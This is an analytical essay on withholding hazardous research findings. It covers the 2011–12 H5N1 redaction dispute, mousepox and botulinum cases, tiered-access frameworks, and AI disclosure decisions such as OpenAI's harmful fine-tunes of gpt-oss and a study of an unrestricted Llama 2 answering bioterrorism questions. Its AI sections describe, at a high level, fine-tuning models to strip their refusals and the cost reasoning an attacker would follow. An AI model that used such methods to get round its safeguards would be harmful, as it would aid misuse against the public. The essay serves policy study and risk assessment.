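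The virus, H5N1, had been killing birds around the world since 1997. It rarely infected people and hardly ever spread between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, notes that scientists dispute this figure because some infected people never see a doctor. Health officials worried that H5N1 might evolve to spread easily among people. In 2006, a panel of experts advised the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to support experiments on how this could happen, and NIH later funded several.

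### The advice to publish the fact without the recipe

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his result at a flu conference in Malta. He called it "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* recounts that he also outlined how his team had done it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

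According to Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns. The health department then asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that included Ehrlich, a retired judge. The board, which the government had created after the 2001 anthrax attacks, had no power to block publication. In 2005 it had supported full publication of work on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. This time its members deliberated for five and a half weeks and agreed unanimously that neither paper should be published in full.

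The health department accepted the advice and made it public on 20 December. The science writer Carl Zimmer reproduced the text on his blog that day. The board wanted the authors to publish their conclusions, explain the benefits of the research and their safety measures, and remove the experimental details and genetic data that would let others repeat the work.

This advice assumed that the finding could be public while the recipe stayed secret. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the members' explanation from January 2012. They wrote that before the experiments, it was uncertain whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals. Now that people knew it could, governments could prepare for a natural outbreak. In CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*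 (2011), Paul Keim, the acting chair, likewise said he believed the researchers had shown that the change could happen, although some people had thought it never would because it had not happened in 15 years.

If the fact could change experts' minds, it could also change an attacker's. In the search model, the announcement raised *p*, the attacker's belief that the goal was achievable. It did not raise *p* to 1, because nobody knew whether a virus that spread between ferrets would also spread between people. The board in effect accepted the added risk because defenders needed the same information.

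The board's members worried more about the recipe. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told the magazine that he was very uncomfortable with redaction at first because he saw it as a slippery slope, but the data and expert analysis convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 review, the board feared deliberate misuse most and was less concerned about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the experiments.

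### No way to share the secret part

The journals would consider redaction only if legitimate researchers could still get the full text. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, asked the government for a "written, transparent plan" to supply the missing information to responsible scientists who requested it. *Nature*'s editor also said that flu researchers needed the full details. A member of Fouchier's team said the team had "grudgingly agreed" to prepare a shortened version, and NIH began looking for a way to share the omitted details.

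On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They wanted to give governments and organisations time to find a solution. The pause lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva in February to discuss what to do. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They tried to work out who would qualify for the full text, which organisation would decide, how to send the information safely and whether recipients could keep it confidential. The participants, mostly flu researchers, concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. They preferred full publication, after a further safety review and an effort to explain the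 research to the public.

American law made a compromise harder. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could either leave basic research open or classify it, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) explains. Export controls were the only option in between, and classification was impractical for work already done in ordinary laboratories. NIH director Francis Collins told the board in March that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out selective release in the near future. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that no agency had been willing to run the system.

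Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, WHO's member states had adopted an agreement on sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Countries where H5N1 was circulating supplied samples and expected useful findings in return. Officials in countries such as Indonesia saw redaction as a decision to withhold those findings from them.

### Why the board reversed its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. Its members heard new, unpublished evidence on how the virus was evolving in the field and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

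In its statement after the meeting, NSABB (2012) gave two main reasons. The revised papers no longer appeared to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and new evidence suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help countries monitor the virus. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), a report from that November, adds that one author had cleared up a misunderstanding by explaining that the altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. This made the finding look less alarming than it had in the autumn, although the virus could still kill ferrets when given to them directly.

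The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would still enable misuse in the near term and doubted it would help defenders soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. The monitoring systems of the time also could not detect a transmissible strain before it spread. David Relman, one of the six, said he had seen no new data to convince him that Fouchier's virus was less dangerous than the natural strain.

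Members also knew by then that they could no longer choose redaction. Berns said this was part of the reason for the reversal, along with the board's view that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. The lack of an access system affected both papers equally, so it can't explain why six members accepted Kawaoka's paper and rejected Fouchier's. They must have judged the contents differently, and the magazine reports that Kawaoka's virus clearly posed less of a threat. But the lack of a system could explain why some of the 12 who voted for Fouchier's paper did so despite their doubts. Keim said even they were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was.

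The process may also have influenced the result. Michael Osterholm, another dissenter, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen speakers who favoured publication, but the board's director at NIH disputed this. (Osterholm also directed the university centre that publishes CIDRAP's news.) NIH had funded the research, managed the board and paid for some members' own work. The virologist Michael Imperiale admitted that this had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience when he voted to publish both papers.

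The board still wanted some secrecy after the reversal. Keim and several colleagues still preferred controlled access, and the board urged the government to develop a system for future cases. The majority approved the recipe in Fouchier's manuscript but asked him to leave out a possible next step. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), the board had heard additional information that could help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and did not want it in the paper.

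The health department agreed to publication on 20 April. Kawaoka's paper appeared online on 2 May, and Fouchier's followed in June.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain a licence under European export-control law before he could send the final manuscript abroad for publication. He received one in April, but Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether such papers need a licence. Export controls can restrict a detailed manuscript, but Fouchier had already announced at a conference that the experiment had worked, and newspapers around the world had reported it.

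### Could the board have kept the recipe secret?

One objection to the board's original advice is that the talk in Malta had already revealed the important information. Three months before the government asked for redaction, the audience learned that the experiment had worked and roughly how Fouchier had done it. Other scientists argued in the press that the remaining details would leak anyway. The WHO participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details, because neither team had used new methods.

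Casadevall made much the same observation but drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted to withhold the recipe because the work was easy to repeat. Both views can be right, because a leading flu laboratory might have filled the gaps in a redacted paper within weeks, while a less experienced group would have needed the details. The Geneva participants were experts and may have underestimated how hard the missing parts would be for others.

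Redaction also could not hide that Fouchier and Kawaoka had both succeeded, using different approaches and finding different sets of mutations. This suggests that a competent attempt had a reasonable chance of success, but the evidence is weak because people hear more about successes than failures.

No one found out how long other scientists would have taken to work out the details. The journals held back both manuscripts while the argument continued, so the redacted versions never came out. During that time the leading researchers had promised not to do such experiments, so the lack of a published replication doesn't show that the work was difficult to replicate. The only known interval is the eight or nine months between the Malta talk and full publication.

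Keim said the details would get out eventually, as those of nuclear bombs had, and that redaction was meant to give vaccine and drug development a head start. This is a better argument for redaction than the hope of permanent secrecy, but it depends on defenders making progress before then. If vaccine developers also have to wait for the details, they may gain little from the delay.

The virologist Vincent Racaniello objected instead that Fouchier's paper made no sense without its methods. He told Zimmer that scientists publish so that others can repeat and extend their findings, and that the best experiments often come from unknown researchers with a fresh view of a problem. A list of approved recipients would probably exclude such people. He also thought the finding enabled nothing except more experiments, because a result in ferrets does not prove that the same mutations would affect transmission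 among people.

Racaniello was right that the missing details were valuable to scientists, but the conclusion was useful without them. It gave governments reason to take the natural threat seriously, even if they didn't know which mutations to look for. Flu researchers wanted the genetic data so that they could look for those mutations, and this was a stronger argument against redaction than the general purpose of scientific papers. Lewis and colleagues count nature as one of the "bad actors" in the resulting dilemma. Publishing the data may help someone who wants to cause an outbreak, while withholding it makes a natural outbreak harder to detect.

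Readers of a redacted paper also have to trust a claim they can't check. Google's quantum researchers dealt with this by publishing a mathematical proof, but biologists have no equivalent for an experiment. If the flu papers had been redacted, readers would have had to rely on the journals' reviewers and on the people who had read the full manuscripts.

Six scientists who had served on the board still defended redaction the following year. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) acknowledged the usual objections: redaction prevents other scientists from repeating the work, removes data that support the paper's conclusions, and may block uses nobody foresees. But they argued that some results are dangerous enough to justify it. The six included Osterholm and Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper,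 and Imperiale, who had voted for it, so a board member could favour full publication in March 2012 and still support redaction in other cases.

More experiments could not have settled the dispute in time. Casadevall and Shenk (2012) pointed out in *The H5N1 Manuscript Redaction Controversy* that nobody could say precisely how useful the mutation data were to health agencies or to terrorists. People had to rely on their judgment and values, and the secrecy of the review made it harder for outsiders to assess that judgment. Ehrlich recalls that people who had not read the manuscripts criticised the board, and that members could not correct inaccurate leaks without breaking confidentiality.

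### The board's four attributes

In its November 2012 report, the board set out four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify redacting a paper, delaying it or limiting who receives it:

1. The research produces a strain that could cause substantial harm to populations of people or animals, for example because it spreads more easily or causes worse disease.
2. The harm could happen in the near term.
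3. Countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
4. Misuse would require little or no further information, and only expertise, technology and materials that are readily accessible.

The board thought that one of the four attributes could be decisive on its own, for example if the possible harm was so great that its timing hardly mattered. If a paper had only some of the attributes, its authors might make smaller changes. The third attribute can also justify a delay until countermeasures are widely available.

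Most of the disagreement over Fouchier's paper concerned attributes one, two and four. The majority thought that the mutations in the revised paper did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that the data did not immediately enable misuse. The minority disagreed on both points. The third attribute left less to dispute because, according to the November report, existing countermeasures were inadequate for a widespread H5N1 emergency. Alberts had said that the altered virus was sensitive to antiviral drugs and some candidate vaccines, but drugs that could work against the virus would be of limited use if there weren't enough of them.

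The fourth attribute matters most for deciding whether to publish a recipe. A paper has it only if an attacker would need both little further information and little specialist expertise. A complete set of instructions does not qualify if only a few specialists have the tacit knowledge to carry them out. An easy procedure with an essential step missing does not qualify either, unless readers can find that step elsewhere. Redaction increases the further information an attacker needs. It may also increase the expertise needed, because reconstructing a missing step takes more expertise than following a printed one.

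However, this attribute measures whether a paper is sufficient for misuse, which is different from uplift. A paper that combines ten steps, all easy to find in textbooks, may give readers everything they need and still add almost nothing. Another paper might supply only the one step that nobody else has solved. Lewis and colleagues compare such information to pieces of a puzzle and say the most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find. They add that a single piece is less dangerous when many others are missing.

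The board's broader checklist partly corrects for this because it includes whether a paper provides new scientific information that someone could misuse, what the benefits would be, and how long they would take to arrive. The board still acknowledged that its 12-to-6 split showed how much such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

### Mousepox, when the result is most of the recipe

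An earlier dispute shows that some findings are hard to separate from their recipes. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is not dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, and some experts feared that a similar change could help smallpox escape its vaccine.

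The journal published the paper in full. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government considered publication safer than withholding the work, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought that information about making smallpox worse could only harm society. Others argued that the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs.

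Another group at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable and that the researchers should not have attempted the experiment. If so, well-informed specialists learned little from the paper, which also weakens the case for it as a warning to them. But a demonstration is more persuasive than a prediction, and people who had never thought of the idea could learn it from the paper.

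Redacting the mousepox paper would have been awkward. The H5N1 papers could report that the viruses spread between ferrets and omit the mutations responsible. The main mousepox finding was the effect of a particular kind of change, so a useful warning to other laboratories had to identify the kind of change to avoid. Even with the laboratory details removed, anyone who understood the warning would have had the central idea (an idea hazard, in Bostrom's terms).

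Holtcamp observes that the researchers and the journal's editors decided on publication without access to classified information about the spread of smallpox, which would have helped them judge whether anyone was likely to have the virus. Lewis and colleagues think the paper needed an especially strong reason for disclosure because, in the worst case, a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilisation.

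### Botulinum, when secrecy delays correction

In October 2013, *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers about an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. The authors reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked to withhold its genetic sequence, which would normally go into a public database. The journal agreed because no treatment for the new toxin existed yet.

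This was close to the compromise the board had recommended for the flu papers. Readers learned that the toxin existed but did not get the information that could help a skilled person produce it. Casadevall and colleagues praised the authors and the journal, and said they knew of no earlier case in the life sciences where information had been redacted for security reasons. They expected the restriction to be temporary, since researchers could probably develop a new antitoxin within a few years. But they asked who would receive the sequence in the meantime, how other scientists would confirm the work, and when the secrecy would end.

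The main problem turned out to be confirming the findings. Other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium that produced the toxin, and their results contradicted the original papers. The toxin differed less from known types than first reported, and an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. The journal published these results in 2016, more than two years after the first papers.

The sequence was therefore kept secret partly because of a wrong claim, and the secrecy made that claim harder to check. Lewis and colleagues point out that the secrecy also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. This made the journal's condition partly self-defeating, because the sequence was supposed to stay secret until there was a treatment.

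Announcing a toxin for which doctors had no antidote could itself have made the toxin more attractive to potential attackers, even though the claim was false. Redaction left this claim, the most alarming part of the papers, in public and removed some of the evidence that specialists needed to correct it.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the missing sequence caused. The other laboratories needed samples of the bacterium as well as genetic data, so publishing the sequence alone might not have exposed the mistake about the antitoxin. But it would have let more people check how unusual the toxin was. Keim had joined in praising the redaction in 2013. In a later commentary, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, he wrote that scientists also have an ethical duty to let others counter potential harm.

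The case is mainly evidence against withholding data without a plan for independent checks. A few outside laboratories could have tested the claim before publication and kept the sequence confidential. The authors would have had to share their material early, possibly with competitors, and someone would have had to decide which laboratories to trust.

### Redaction and tiered access today

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers more detailed guidance for such decisions. The Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the framework for its own biosecurity studies. Researchers assess a project before it starts, while it is under way, and before publication. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two scores into one of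 four risk groups. Managers use the result, the researchers' explanations and sometimes advice from independent experts to decide what to release.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
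| Critical | Do not do the research |

The board's first recommendation for the H5N1 papers corresponds to the second row. In the third row, RAND goes further and withholds the results too, in case the fact alone is too dangerous to publish. Deciding this before anyone gives a talk is much easier than trying to withdraw the fact afterwards.

The scores are rough. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid can treat a 0.01% chance of misuse and a 1% chance as equally likely, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. They recommend extra care with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. One of their expert advisers also warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even when only people who need it are supposed to see it.

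Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda as evidence that open publication can help attackers, because its deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western scientific literature. Lewis and colleagues instead attribute al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons to American officials' concern about bioterrorism. Both could be true, since that concern may have suggested the goal and published papers may have supplied some of the methods. The programme never produced a usable weapon, so it is better evidence that attackers read scientific papers than that those papers are enough to build a weapon.

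A paper in *Science* from October 2025 used the kind of access system that the government had failed to create in 2012. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They published the general finding and described an improvement to the software. They gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who is asking and why, and grants access in tiers based on how hazardous the material is.

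This arrangement answers two of the questions from Geneva, because a named organisation makes the decisions and applicants know where to apply. The authors arranged it before publication, whereas the flu researchers had submitted full manuscripts before the government started looking for a system. The arrangement still relies on recipients to keep the material confidential, and it suits data and code better than a finding like the mousepox result, where the general conclusion reveals much of the method.

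US policy since 2012 has focused on reviewing research before it begins. On the first day of the board's March meeting, the government released a policy for federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Funding agencies had to look for projects likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. If a project posed risks, the agencies could ask for redaction, classify the work or refuse to fund it. Epstein notes that this policy would have covered both H5N1 projects.

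In 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for funding research that could make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. One condition was that researchers expected to share the resulting information broadly, to benefit global health. This avoided some future disputes over redaction, because the department would not fund work whose results it would have to keep secret. Another was that the virus could evolve naturally. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy, which covers a wider range of pathogens, for omitting that condition. Like the earlier policies, that policy applies only to government-funded research.

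An executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make pathogens more harmful, until a new policy was in place. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. These measures mainly govern which experiments receive public money and leave much of the decision about a finished paper to its authors, their institutions and the journal. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended that publishers, funders and security agencies develop criteria for redaction. It also called for secure platforms that would give genuine researchers different levels of access and record who had used the data.

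## What AI researchers have published and what they have held back

The US government had an advisory board review the H5N1 flu papers. In the AI cases that follow, researchers and companies decided for themselves what to publish, and they made very different choices.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the text generator that two students later rebuilt, and held back the weights of its larger versions. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that OpenAI worried about people mass-producing fake news, product reviews and comments. OpenAI released the weights in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Later in 2019, a team at the University of Washington was more open with Grover, a model it had built to write fake news so that people could study the threat. The team published code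 for building the model and its dataset. At first, researchers had to email the team for the larger versions' weights, but within months anyone could download them.

Two later studies tested how much a model without safeguards could help someone do serious harm. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues let volunteers question an unrestricted version of Llama 2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI made harmful versions of the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. The table compares all these decisions about what to publish with those of Lermen and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues, and with Anthropic's redactions to the November 2026 assessment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

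| Case | The fact | The recipe | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Published | Published in enough detail for two students to rebuild the model | Released in stages |
| Grover, 2019 | Published | Code published | On request at first, then public |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Published, with the cost | Basic concept published, data and exact methods withheld | Kept within the research group |
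| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Published, with selected answers | Outlined, with detailed chat logs withheld | Team started from a variant already public |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | Published, with test scores | Partly published, with more shown to reviewers | Harmful versions kept, ordinary model released |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026 | Published | Published | Published |
| Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment, 2026 | Conclusions published | Most of the key evidence withheld | Not part of the assessment |

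The fact of feasibility is public in every row of the table, but a team that kept its finding secret would not appear there. The teams differed most in how they handled the recipe.

### OpenAI's harmful versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in two sizes that anyone could download. Developers of earlier open models had estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this measure flawed because a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. Before the release, they fine-tuned the larger model themselves. They made one version that almost never refused, and others that they also tried to make as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

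The study assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker would more likely lack the expertise, or the money for experiments before the final training run, than the money for the run itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the final run took 2.1 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum.

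Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The harmful version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In cybersecurity, no version beat o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

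The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance it. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive in biology with the version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm. The comparison probably understated what those two models could do, because the team didn't fine-tune them for harm. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

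The study's "worst case" had limits, though. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, OpenAI did not ask reviewers to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the weights, which an attacker with far less money could use as a starting point.

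### Were the details only high-level?

OpenAI did not release the weights of the harmful versions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that attackers might learn from their paper how to repeat the work, but they thought the benefits of transparency outweighed the risk "because we only share high-level details".

In the paper, the team also named several of its data sources and reported which additions improved the results and which did not. But it held back a good deal. METR and the other reviewers received a detailed description of the data mix and the training tasks, and METR signed a nondisclosure agreement. As far as the published accounts show, nobody outside OpenAI received the company's own training software.

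A novice could do little with the paper. Wallace and colleagues point out that building some of the datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. They were worried about an attacker with a technical team and more than a million dollars. Like the skilled small group in the earlier table, such an attacker can fill in missing details, so the redaction gave the least protection against them.

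But such an attacker may not have needed the paper. Researchers had already published many ways of making open models stop refusing, and people had uploaded "uncensored" versions of several, so the paper must have been almost no help with that part of the work. It probably helped more with the specialised versions, because fewer people had tried to make them and each attempt cost more.

Wallace and colleagues also had a reason to limit redaction, since they hoped other developers would use their approach to test their own open releases. But a capable attacker could follow any description clear enough for another company's safety team. OpenAI could have given the details privately to developers who asked, as it did with reviewers, although someone would then have had to decide which developers to trust.

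Other organisations have since taken up the idea. Tse and colleagues write that developers should treat such tests as a necessary step before releasing weights. They add that a developer has to consider the whole range of variants people might make from a model, not just the version it releases. If developers follow this advice, many more laboratories will make dangerous variants and write about them. An attacker could then combine information from these papers, even if every team publishes only high-level details.

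### What a reassuring result tells an attacker

Attackers also learn from a finding that a dangerous variant is disappointing. In the search model, the finding lowers *V*, the value of success. Suppose the earlier attacker, who has a 20% chance of success per attempt and values the variant at 20 times the cost of an attempt, reads that the variant is no better than models anyone can download. If the attacker now values it at only four times the cost, the expected return on an attempt is 0.8 of its cost, and the project isn't worth starting.

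Defenders want such a paper to discourage attackers, but it can also redirect them. Researchers who compare several open models on the same dangerous tasks show an attacker which one is the best starting point. Reporting what did not work also shortens the attacker's search. Suppose an attacker has ten equally promising ideas, and exactly one works. Finding it takes 5.5 attempts on average. If a paper rules out three of the others, the average falls to four. Saving 1.5 attempts hardly matters at $30 per attempt, but it does at several hundred thousand dollars.

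A study's stated limitations can help attackers in a similar way. Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Honest researchers have to include such a list because readers can't judge a negative result without knowing how thorough the testing was, but an attacker can use the same list to decide what to try next.

One of their results suggests a barrier that remains after publication. They estimated that their cybersecurity version would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many tries is feasible for someone searching a copy of a program offline, but someone attacking a live system has to avoid notice. At an assumed 1% risk of detection per try, the chance of getting through 367 tries undetected is about 2.5%.

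The reassuring finding about gpt-oss probably helped defenders more than attackers, who learned mainly that an expensive project would produce nothing special. But if companies announce every worst-case test that their models pass, and only those, outsiders will notice when a company runs the test and then goes quiet or delays a release. They may guess that the fine-tuning worked, so the company's silence would give them weak evidence of feasibility.

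### Open models since August 2025

The comparison with o3 soon became outdated. A timeline in Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists four major open-weight releases between February and August 2026. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models take about four months to match the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed leaders as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

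These estimates compare general ability, and an open model could be further ahead or behind in biology or hacking. Still, a model that is three months behind the leaders of late 2026 is almost certainly far more capable than o3. The gpt-oss study was good evidence about the risk of one release in August 2025, but it cannot show what a harmful version of Kimi K3.1 Pro could do. Wallace and colleagues expected this and warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability.

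The paper's approach may have stayed useful longer than its result, because anyone can try it on a newer model. The disclosure statement discusses how much detail the paper gives but does not mention future models.

Companies that release open models tend to withhold the recipe. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. Withholding it does little to stop an attacker, who can fine-tune the finished weights without it.

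### A biology study with its chat logs withheld

Gopal and colleagues asked 17 volunteers to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The volunteers put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2. Meta's ordinary chat version almost always refused. The second version, which outside developers had fine-tuned to answer anything and the team had trained further on virology papers, nearly always tried to help. Nobody found enough information to obtain the virus within the one to three hours allowed, although one volunteer came very close.

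The team limited the danger partly by choosing the 1918 virus as its example, which would probably fail to spread today because most people have some immunity to its modern descendants. The researchers also withheld the detailed chat logs, removed the key information from a diagram, and chose which answers to print so as not to reveal anything hazardous that was not readily available elsewhere. Readers with a legitimate interest can request more logs, and the team considers each request separately, without published criteria.

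The study's main weakness is that it had no group with only a search engine. Every volunteer could use both models and the web. The unrestricted version answered questions that the ordinary one refused, but the results don't show how far the volunteers would have got without either model. The later Active Site trial included an internet-only group, which completed the core laboratory tasks about as often as the participants with AI.

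Gopal and colleagues did not dispute that people could have found the information online or in print. They claimed that language models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This clarifies the claim but does not support it, because only a comparison with ordinary searching could show whether the models were quicker.

Their reply also applies to their own paper. Several volunteers learned within hours that a person with suitable laboratory skills could feasibly obtain the virus, and everyone who reads the paper learns this too. If believing it is feasible affects behaviour, withholding the chat logs does not remove that effect. The researchers may well have thought this a risk worth taking, because they wanted lawmakers to hold developers liable for catastrophes that follow from released weights, and lawmakers were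 unlikely to act on a warning that did not describe the danger.

The team measured the volunteers' progress against a checklist it had drawn up privately, so without the logs, readers cannot check whether the person who "came very close" really did.

### Anthropic's redactions and the commercial motive

In the November 2026 assessment, METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The assessment did not involve a dangerous variant, but Anthropic redacted evidence that might help other developers move faster. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the main conclusion, which was that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

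A competitor that doubted whether AI agents could speed up its research that much now has proof of feasibility and a good reason to spend more on them. It still has to find out how Anthropic does it, and the redactions cover at least some of the evidence that would help.

Anthropic's stated reason fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. If less careful developers catch up sooner, everyone has less time to make powerful models safe, and Anthropic loses customers to them. Both motives probably mattered, and an outsider can't tell from the redactions which mattered more. A commercial motive doesn't make the redactions wrong, since the information would speed up a reckless rival whatever Anthropic's reasons for hiding it. But it gives the company an incentive to hide more than safety requires, and readers can't see where it has done so.

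The agreement between METR and Anthropic partly deals with this. METR kept the right to report that Anthropic had redacted something, and to say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further. METR had seen none that would, but the public cannot check this. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress demand the full version. Members of Congress do not compete with Anthropic, so commercial secrecy alone would be a weak reason not to show it to them in confidence.

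### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for this question. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or sharing it among themselves, and whether they could use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they would read and understand the research, how much else they would need, and whether they could adapt knowledge meant for defence.

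They conclude from this that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs between parts of a publication. A scientific insight is most useful to groups just below the leading researchers, code helps less capable groups, and weights help those who can't afford the training. The invented attackers in the earlier table follow the same pattern.

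Shevlane and Dafoe begin their questions about defenders in the same way, by asking whether defenders already know about the problem and whether they could use the details. They then ask how many more people would work on a solution if the research were public, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. A warning does little good if defenders have all heard it already or can't do anything about the problem.

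Researchers often say that their paper adds little because similar work is already out or another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument altogether and have researchers ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. OpenAI relied on this argument when it based its case for releasing gpt-oss partly on the abilities of other companies' open models.

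The rule is wrong as a prediction of the harm from one release. Kimi K2 was already available, and withholding gpt-oss would not have changed that. The rule makes more sense as a norm for a profession. If five laboratories are about to finish the same dangerous work, each can truthfully say that withholding its own results would achieve nothing because of the other four, even though all five together could keep the work private.

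### Why the norm for software flaws may not fit

Many AI researchers borrowed their views on disclosure from computer security, where the norm is a short embargo followed by publication. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this often works. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own. Publishing the full details after a month therefore does defenders little harm and pushes the maker to fix the flaw.

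Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is even less like software, because a centrifuge design would help a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

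Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often hard to patch because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, relying on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. No software update can change that habit. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would mean monitoring many innocent ones.

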